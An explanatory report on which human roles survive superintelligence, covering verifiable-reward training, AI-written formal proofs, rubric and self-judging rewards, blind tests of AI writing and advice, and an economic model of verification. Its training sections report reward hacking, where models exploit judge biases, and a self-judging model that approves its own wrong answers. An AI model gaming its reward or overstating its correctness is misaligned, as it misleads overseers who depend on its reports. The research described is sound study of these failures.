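# Human Survival and Purpose After Superintelligence: What Roles Remain in Unverifiable Domains

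## The proposed division of labor and what "unverifiable" means

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Writers who imagine human life alongside it often propose the same division of labor. Machines do all the work whose results somebody can check, such as proving theorems, writing software or reading scans, while people decide what they want, what the results mean to them and what to aim for next.

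The proposed division of labor is most concrete in mathematics, because machines already do part of their share. Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* compares the mathematician of the near future to a research director, who sets a goal, guides several AI systems, makes sure the question they pursue matches the scientific aim, and interprets their findings without mastering every detail.

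By definition, a superintelligent system outperforms people at practically everything, including many tasks that nobody can check. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about people in charge of a vastly more intelligent system, grants that humans may stay competitive in some niches but assumes that none of these will matter for economic or political power. On that assumption, a human role needs some basis other than people being better at it, such as their right to decide or other people caring who does it.

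Verification means finding out whether a result is what somebody wanted, and "human checking" means verification by a person. A task is verifiable if people can check its result quickly, with few resources and by an agreed standard, such as writing a formal proof or code that comes with tests. An unverifiable domain is an area that has no such check.

### How a check becomes a training signal

The line between checkable and uncheckable work matters because of how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score, the reward; the training procedure then adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For chat models the score had usually come from a second model that imitated people's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the same training objective, put a plain checking program in place of the second model, and called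 the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It goes as follows:

1. The model gets a problem, for example a school-level word problem in arithmetic.
2. It writes several complete answers.
3. A fixed program checks each one, by comparing the final number with an answer key or, for code, by running a set of tests.
4. An answer that passes earns a fixed reward. An answer that fails earns nothing.
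5. The procedure shifts the model toward the answers that passed and moves on to the next problem.

*DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity to maximize as the average, over the answers *y* that the model writes to a problem *x*, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The second term measures how far the model in training, π_θ, has drifted from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the same model before this stage began. β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25, so in a simplified version each pass counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below. If all eight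 pass or all eight fail, every answer scores exactly the average, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time, and a checker that can run repeatedly without a person reading the answers.

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general rule. How easily one can train AI to do a task, he wrote, is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He broke verifiability down into five properties:

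1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the outcome of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take far less effort to make than to test. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it does a population any good. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand makes every later check quick, which is how the coding-practice site LeetCode works.

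Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have set for it, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But he observes that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few tasks that would show how well AI does when checking is hard. Wei's rule also predicts success at checkable tasks without implying failure at the rest. He does expect a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others, but the proposed division of labor needs a stronger claim than his, because AI could be relatively weak at a task and still beat every human at it.

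### Checkable work in 2026

On checkable tasks, the past year has gone largely as Wei predicted. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so AI companies have an automatic checker for research-level mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the code is 13 million lines long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a community effort at the same task since 2024, compiled the code himself.

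That work put a known proof into a new form, but AI agents have also produced a new proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, describes about 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours and proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) cites an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing power cost several million dollars.

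On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he worked out with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. Few people had expected it so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 percent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

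Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a smaller example from software. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new code passed zlib's test suite, and the AI proved that compressing any input under a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof is correct, but the theorem would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged and never made a file smaller. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that when a machine can test every output against a specification, the remaining risk is that the specification differs from the goal, as it does here.

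The mathematical results also left a role for people. Anthropic states that people in the Fermat project occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. That line mattered because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would not prove the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified Alpöge's proof within a day, lists four checks. One is that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The other three checks were mechanical: dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate programs accepted the proof. Hindustan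 Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) later reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet matched the statement to the real problem, but the communities' November 21 account contradicts this.

Even the mechanical part can fail. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), demonstrated a bug in Lean, since patched, that let it accept a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem. The certifiers of the Riemann proof guarded against such bugs by running several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The Navier–Stokes work had a different kind of flaw. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code and the accompanying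 paper contain different proofs. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but readers of the paper may be learning a different argument from the one that was certified.

Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had supplied. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in Hindustan Times, concluded that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Almost everyone already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians wanted to know why it holds, and checking the proof in Lean does not explain that.

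### Four reasons why a check may be missing

There is no standard classification of unverifiable domains. The four-part classification below is this report's own, though parts of it appear in several of the works cited.

Some questions have a right answer that emerges late or costs too much to find out. A homeowner will know whether a roof repair was good work after ten winters. Wei's bison diet belongs in this category, as do most questions in medicine, which has nothing comparable to Lean. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to letting coding agents run unattended, uses the term "delayed field truth" for what engineers learn from real customers' responses after software is put into use. Better tests and more money can make some of these questions easier to settle. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that formal proof could establish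 that a set of security policies is consistent or that a contract written as code caps a party's liability, and that such problems are easier than research mathematics. Checks can also become outdated. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that an auditor who samples a machine's decisions may miss that the right answers have changed while the incoming cases look the same as before.

Elsewhere the only standard is how people respond. A joke at dinner is good if the people at the table laugh, and no further fact could prove them wrong. Economists have long worked with a version of this distinction. The Overcoming Bias blog post *What Info Is Verifiable?* notes that people can buy insurance against rain tomorrow, because a court can establish whether it rained, but nobody sells insurance against feeling discouraged tomorrow. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* excludes goals such as a Nobel-worthy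 novel from automated loops because no repeatable check could determine when the agent should stop, and it treats a score from a second AI model as that model's opinion. Ordinary software also depends partly on personal judgment. The programmer Alperen Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, because each tests for what matters to them. Where there is no answer key, companies can still train models on records of human responses.

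A third group consists of matters that an authorized act settles. A child has no correct name to discover until the parents register one, and that name is then correct because they chose it. Elections and an organization's choice of its goals work the same way. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies ways of checking AI output, strictly separates a record that somebody approved an action from evidence that an answer is true or that the action succeeded. The Riemann proof had its certificate a day after its release, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the following month that the Clay Institute had still not decided whether Alpöge would get the prize, whose rules date from what the institute's president called "a pre-AI era". More checking of the proof cannot answer that question, and the institute would still have to make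 the decision even if a machine could predict it perfectly.

Finally, people value some things for who made them. A grandmother keeps her grandson's drawing on the refrigerator, and a better drawing by a machine would not replace it. The quality of such things is often easy to assess, but improving it doesn't help a machine compete. People can check who made them if there are witnesses or records. Who does the work also accounts for part of the price of many paid services, from live music to pastoral care. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard may have been reacting this way when he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the Riemann proof came from AI, although he also complained that no human yet fully understands the proof.

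Most real activities mix these cases. Understanding AI raises the question of whether models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. A planner can check whether the hall seats 120 people, but finds out only later whether the marquee can withstand a storm. The guests' enjoyment depends on their own response, the couple decides the guest list, and the best man's speech loses most of its value if he did not write it. If machines do the verifiable part of a wedding, these four parts remain, and a person's claim to each rests on different grounds.

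### Facts and judgments

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, divides the work between people and machines differently, by separating fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the more accurate reader, human or machine. What immigration policy a country should have and how to weigh one neighbor's right to play music against another's right to quiet are questions of judgment, with no single right answer. Schneier imagines people working out the rules while machines apply them and send the hard cases back.

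Schneier's judgment-based decisions are mainly those that an authorized act settles. By mentioning feelings, he also includes some cases where a response is the only standard. Questions whose answers become clear only later fall on the factual side of his line, since whether a diet works is as much a matter of fact as whether a tumor is malignant. His line would therefore give machines many questions that can't be checked quickly, while a line drawn at verifiability would leave those questions to people. He doesn't discuss things that people value because of who made them, except perhaps when he calls justice an inherently human quality.

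Keith Douglas, commenting on the essay, asked whether such decisions should stay with people because people are better at them or because the decisions are grave enough to call for caution. If the claim is about skill, he noted, people once said the same of grandmaster chess. Schneier's wording allows both readings, since he speaks of roles that "should" remain human and also predicts that value judgments "likely" will. Once AI is superintelligent, only the claim about who ought to decide holds up. Another commenter argued that once a society has chosen how to combine its members' values, there probably is a best immigration policy, and that AI would find it more easily than people do. People would still have to choose how to combine those values, but their role would be much smaller, perhaps a single decision where there had been thousands.

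### What the scenario takes for granted

Even if human and machine work could be cleanly divided, the scenario would still depend on several conditions that have little to do with the nature of the tasks. Machines have to defer to people. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) makes this a founding condition for his team at Microsoft, writing that the technology "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". People have to be able to judge machines' work, even when it takes far more effort to check than to produce. Their wants have to remain their own while machines help to inform and entertain them. They need an income even if the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages rather than to owners of capital, falls toward zero. And the state has to keep protecting them when it no longer depends on their work.

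## How machines learn tasks that have no answer key

Researchers can use the training procedure that works for arithmetic on tasks with no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter, because the procedure needs only a score, which can come from any source. For arithmetic, a program produces the score by comparing each answer with the key. For tasks without a key, researchers have replaced that program with a model that predicts which answer people would choose, a model that applies a checklist, or a model that grades its own work.

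### Reward models

The oldest of these substitutes begins with people. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a number *r*, so that the answers people picked tend to get the higher numbers. The usual formula turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted choice:

$$P(\text{a rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

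If the reward model scores one letter 2 and another 1, it predicts that a rater would pick the first about 73 percent of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. It can then score as many letters as the training requires, including letters no person has read.

People supply a sample of their preferences, and the machine extrapolates from it imperfectly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting. Longer training can make this worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that, beyond a certain point, raising the score from a learned reward model lowers the score from a "gold" model that stands in for the real goal. Researchers use the term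 "reward hacking" for cases where the score rises while the quality it should measure falls.

### Rubrics scored by another model

A rubric breaks quality down into criteria that a judge can answer with yes or no. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In their method, another model reads an answer *y* to a question *x* and decides for every criterion *j* whether the answer meets it (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0). Each criterion has a weight *w*, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

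$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a condolence letter should name the person who died (weight 3), offer some specific help (weight 2) and fit on one page (weight 1). A letter that names the person and fits on a page but offers no help scores (3 + 1)/(3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67. The training procedure compares it with the model's other attempts at the same letter:

| Letter | Criteria met | Score | Difference from group average |
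|---|---|---|---|
| A | name, length | 4/6 = 0.67 | +0.08 |
| B | all three | 6/6 = 1.00 | +0.42 |
| C | name | 3/6 = 0.50 | −0.08 |
| D | length | 1/6 = 0.17 | −0.42 |

The average is 0.58. Training makes letters like B much more likely and letters like D much less likely, with small shifts for A and C. The full version of Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. A checker that passed only perfect letters would have failed A, but here the model learns something from it. Pass-or-fail training is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion.

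People did little of the work in this experiment. OpenAI's models used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 questions in medicine and as many in science. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, attempted each question 16 times, and GPT-4o-mini, which is also small and is cheap to run, marked the attempts. Compared with the same model trained on plain marks out of ten, the best version trained with these criteria did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark, because fixed weights for each criterion can be brittle.

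The HealthBench gain may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini marked both the training and the test, so a model that had learned the judge's quirks would have done well on both. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. A second experiment, on 3,500 HealthBench questions, compared sources of rubrics. Models scored 35.9 percent after training on machine-written rubrics based on reference answers, 34.8 percent with human-written rubrics and 32.0 percent with machine-written rubrics made without reference answers. Models trained on plain marks scored 23.9 percent. Reference answers made the machine-written rubrics more effective, and those rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones.

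The method has since spread. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. *R2-Write* (2026) applies rubrics to creative writing and reports that human experts agreed with the verdicts of three judge models about 90 percent of the time. The experts saw each verdict before assessing it, which made agreement easier to reach than if they had graded the writing independently.

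### How models exploit the judge

A judge's mark contains more than quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the real quality of the answer, *B* is what the answer gains from the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and ε is noise. Training raises *J*, and it can do so by raising *B* alone.

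In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They also work at Scale AI, and three of them worked on the 2025 study. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a much stronger model as the judge. A panel of three leading models not used in the training then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

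For criteria that the weak training judge had only just begun to credit, the share of credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion or for a claim that the answer never stated.

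A better judge did not solve the other problem, the rubrics themselves. When panel models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they favored the model trained under the strong judge on 85.8 percent of questions, but without the rubrics they favored the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and it is hard to list in advance every way an answer can go wrong. For example, a condolence letter that names the dead, offers help and fits on one page can still be chilling.

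The panel's members are also models, and the study did only one training run per setup. However, they agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as human experts agree with one another.

Fixes exist, but their measured gains are small. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every step, so the model never trains on the same list of criteria twice. This raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

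### Models that judge their own work

Self-rewarding training uses no outside judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes several answers, scores them itself and trains on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A later version also has the model compare its own judgments, so that its judging improves along with its answers. Many of these methods still start from human-written prompts or a human-defined format for judging. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a very small model trained on its own verdicts did almost as well on medical and science questions as it did when trained on verdicts from much larger outside judges.

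A model's scores for its own answers can hide the fact that training has not improved them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about school arithmetic while keeping the answer key hidden from it. To keep its accuracy low, the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Training raised the share of its answers that it approved from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. A panel of outside judges that accepted an answer only if models from three different families all agreed still accepted 55 percent of the wrong ones.

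Zhou shows that the gap between the approval rate and the true accuracy can never exceed the model's error rate:

$$\text{approval rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

When the model could reason in writing and got 84 percent right before training, the gap was only about 9 points. Self-judging is therefore riskiest where a model is weak. Zhou also cut the judge's approval of wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 percent by making it solve the problem and commit to an answer before using the one under review.

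Having the judge solve the problem first works for arithmetic because correct solutions end in the same number. It would not work for condolence letters, because two good ones may not share a sentence and the judge would have nothing to match. The available test for such work is to show it to people.

### Blind tests of literary writing

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing. The writers and three AI models had the same assignment, which was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the texts in pairs without knowing who had written each one. No writer judged their own work.

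In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works. The odds ratios below compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human one, so values above 1 favor AI. These ratios look more dramatic than the underlying choices, so the table also gives the estimated share of comparisons that the fine-tuned models won.

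| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 (no significant difference) |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 (58 percent) | 5.42 (70 percent) |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 (74 percent) | 16.65 (80 percent) |

Experts strongly preferred the human texts until the models were fine-tuned on the author's books, and then they leaned toward the AI texts. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed the expert writers afterward and report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that the writers became less confident in their own judgment after learning they had preferred AI text.

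The contest tested imitation, which suits a model that has just been trained on everything the author published. Nobody tested the writers in their own voices or over the length of a novel. On the other hand, the models date from 2024 and have since had several successors.

Results from later tests are mixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared short human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's. A blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), objects that an AI had chosen the human passages and that some were not especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) asked 50 readers whether poems were by established poets or by a model. They judged 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the model's poems to be human.

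Human writing has fared better against AI in longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared a published human translation with an AI translation of the same 8,000-word excerpt. In close reading, they chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68 percent. When they read straight through, they chose it in 19 of 30, too few to rule out chance. They could not reliably tell which version was the AI's.

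Comparing texts in pairs also can't show whether a model keeps writing the same thing. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) collects findings that AI poems keep returning to rhyme and quatrains, and that AI stories reuse plot elements, while human plots rarely recur. A reader who compares only two stories can't tell that the model has written much the same plot many times before.

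### Blind tests of moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the wording of GPT-4's answers.

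Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a companion study, GPT's moral explanations also rated slightly higher than ordinary people's. Scientific American, which covered the work before peer review, cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's advice to be skeptical of such tests.

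One possible flaw is that GPT-4o saw some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by testing an earlier GPT-4 on 20 columns published after its release. They also gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. Their 187 raters included 18 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful, with a difference of 0.11 on a seven-point scale, well within the margin of error. Raters who chose between two pieces picked the AI's 57 percent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 percent of the time, but there were so few of them that the true figure could be well above or below half.

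People were more likely to choose a human's advice when they knew its source. In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6 percent wanted a human adviser before they had read any advice. Among those who read both pieces of advice with labels, 53.2 percent chose the human's, compared with 46.3 percent of those who read them without labels.

All these ratings measure approval. Zhou's model became more convincing without becoming more accurate, and only checking its answers against a hidden answer key revealed the problem. Appiah's dilemmas have no answer key, so nobody can run the same test on moral advice.

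### Predicting a liking and having one

A reward model learns from people's past choices to predict what they will like, and anyone can test its predictions against new choices. Predicting what people will like is therefore a verifiable task, even where their liking is the only standard. Enormous amounts of data already exist for it, and by Wei's rule that checkable tasks are the easiest to train for, machines should become very good at it.

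Predicting a preference is different from having one. A woman who loves a song wants to hear it again and misses it when the radio stops playing it. A system can predict all of this without wanting to hear anything. Whether some AI systems have preferences of their own is an open question, but neither winning a blind test nor answering consistently is evidence that they do. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to two models 1,000 times each, asking whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent, and mostly avoided the question otherwise. A person who answered like that would hardly count as having a view. The second model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2 percent of the time, but a printed card would give the same answer every time without having any preference.

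Training a model to predict what people will like also requires deciding which people. The expert readers disliked prompted AI prose that the general readers preferred to the human texts, so a publisher training a model for fiction would have to decide which group to please. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses an early program, MedEthEx, that learned to predict one medical ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A modern reward model can learn from thousands of raters who disagree, but it reduces their ratings to a single score, and somebody has to choose the raters and decide how much each one counts.

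### Is taste a human advantage?

Many people in technology now expect taste to remain a human advantage, and Luke Drago makes a tentative case for this in *The Future of Taste*. He defines taste as an "opinionated vision for what something should be" and the conviction to pursue it before there is much evidence that it will work. He argues that taste is harder to train than coding, because code has right answers but nobody can look up which company to found. Giving a model feedback on that choice would mean letting it found companies and waiting years to see which survived. Past successes are a poor guide, since most good ideas looked impossible until they worked. Drago claims the advantage only "for a while", and he concedes at the end that the next model might have better taste than everyone.

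His starting observation, that language models had memorized most of human knowledge without making a single discovery, no longer holds after the proofs of 2026, at least in a field with an automatic checker. His point about slow feedback still explains why machines might learn to pick companies later than they learn to write code. But slow feedback handicaps people too, since a founder learns from only the handful of companies they start in a lifetime. Scarce feedback would favor people only if they learned more from each case than machines do, and a superintelligent system would presumably learn more than people.

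*When AI Has Better Taste Than You*, an essay based partly on a conversation with Ivan Zhao, who runs the software company Notion, argues that taste is less subjective than it seems. We say a friend has excellent taste in music when they keep finding songs that other music lovers enjoy. That friend is good at predicting what a discerning audience will like, and a machine can learn to do the same. *Taste Is Not a Moat* adds that taste is easy to copy. Its author, a programmer, chooses between pairs of designs or sentences presented by an AI, explains each choice, and has the AI condense the explanations into a page that guides its later work. TikTok similarly learns from the swipes of millions of users, none of whom needs good taste. The programmer compares taste to an investor's edge, which shrinks as others catch up.

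These replies work against taste as prediction but are weaker against the person who changes what others value. *When AI Has Better Taste Than You* makes an exception for such people, citing the novelist Alice Walker, who found new readers for Zora Neale Hurston after Hurston had died in obscurity. A forecast based on what readers already liked would probably have counted against the attempt. A machine might still make such a choice and argue for it well. But Walker was staking her reputation on Hurston. If readers give weight to that, who was speaking gave her an advantage that a machine with equally good judgment would lack.

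### Which missing checks the methods replace

These training methods most weaken the case for having people do the work when people's response is the only standard. There are records of which jokes, short fiction and consoling letters people liked, and in several blind tests machines trained on such records already do as well as professionals or better. People are still needed as the audience, because without them there would be no response to predict, but they don't have to be the writers.

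When the answer to a question arrives late, these methods use a substitute for it. HealthBench, for example, measures agreement with criteria that physicians wrote, not whether patients recovered. If physicians are wrong about a diet, a model trained on their criteria learns the same mistake, and only actual trials, which take time, can correct it. The delay gives people no lasting advantage over machines, because they have to wait for the same results.

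The methods do not change matters that an authorized act settles, such as the award of the Clay Institute's prize. They do improve the advice decision-makers can get, and those who come to trust that advice may follow it more often.

They also don't apply to things that people value for who made them, because a blind test hides the maker. But the text itself is no longer reliable evidence of who wrote it. Readers could not tell the machine's poems from the poets', and a leading detection program flagged only 3 percent of the fine-tuned excerpts as AI-generated. Anyone who cares whether a person wrote a text will increasingly need a witness or a record.

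## Checking machine output as human work

Even if machines write letters and give advice, someone may still have to check whether the results are what people wanted. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become one of the main jobs left for people. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people do. They argue that once machine work costs almost nothing, growth depends on how much of it people can check.

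### Two costs and four zones

The model gives every task *i* a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is

$$c_A(i)=\frac{H_i}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})}$$

*H* is the task's complexity, roughly how many hard-to-measure details decide whether the work is good. Business strategy has a high *H*. *K*<sub>C</sub> is compute, the computing capacity AI systems run on. *A* is public knowledge, such as published research, and *K*<sub>IP</sub> is knowledge firms keep private, such as records of unusual cases. More compute or more knowledge makes a task cheaper to automate.

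The cost to verify is

$$c_H(i)=\frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S}$$

Here *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a startup. *w* is the wage, and *S* is the checker's accumulated experience, which lowers the cost because a veteran can often foresee how a job will turn out.

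The formula multiplies the wage by the whole delay until the outcome is known, even if reading the work takes only an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating approval as a liability, so that whoever approves an investment is responsible for it until it pays off or fails. Under the formula, a ten-year investment costs ten times as much to check as a one-year investment.

A firm gives a task to a machine if *c*<sub>A</sub> is below the wage, and it can afford to check the result if *c*<sub>H</sub> is below its checking budget, *B*. These two conditions sort all tasks into four zones. Take an invented economy with a wage of 100, a checking budget of 50, checkers with an experience of 10, and four tasks of equal weight:

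| Task | *c*<sub>A</sub> | Delay | *c*<sub>H</sub> | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a spreadsheet | 5 | 1 | 10 | Safe Industrial: machines do it and people can afford to check it |
| Drafting a pension plan | 5 | 20 | 200 | Runaway Risk: machines do it but checking costs too much |
| Repairing a pipe | 400 | 1 | 10 | Human Artisan: people do it and can afford to check it |
| Turning around a failing school | 400 | 20 | 200 | Pure Tacit: people do it but checking costs too much |

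Machines can affordably do two of the four tasks, so their share, *m*<sub>A</sub>, is 0.5. People can affordably check two of the four, so *m*<sub>H</sub> is also 0.5. The verifiable share, *s*<sub>v</sub>, counts only tasks that meet both conditions. Here that is the spreadsheet alone, or 0.25. The measurability gap is the difference between what machines can do and what people can check:

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

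The gap is 0 even though a machine is already drafting the pension plan with nobody checking it. The pipe repair offsets the pension plan in the subtraction, because people can check the repair but machines can't yet do it cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be zero or negative while machines do unchecked work. The difference *m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>v</sub>, here 0.25, measures that work directly.

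If compute grows eightfold, the cost of automating the pipe repair and the school falls from 400 to 50. That is below the wage, so machines take over both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks machines can affordably do, *m*<sub>A</sub> | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tasks people can affordably check, *m*<sub>H</sub> | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Verifiable share, *s*<sub>v</sub> | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Measurability gap, Δ*m* | 0 | 0.5 |
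| Automated but unchecked, *m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>v</sub> | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The share of machines' work that people can check has doubled to half, but twice as many tasks now run unchecked. The only work left for people in this economy is checking spreadsheets and pipes.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of this from data. They take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of compute as given, and define experience and complexity without units. They also thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with the manuscript. In issue 447 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark liked the paper's ideas but wondered whether its theory sections were AI-generated "theory slop", included more for show than for support, and added that there was no real way to know. Readers can still see from the formulas which assumptions the conclusions depend on.

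### Who pays for a check

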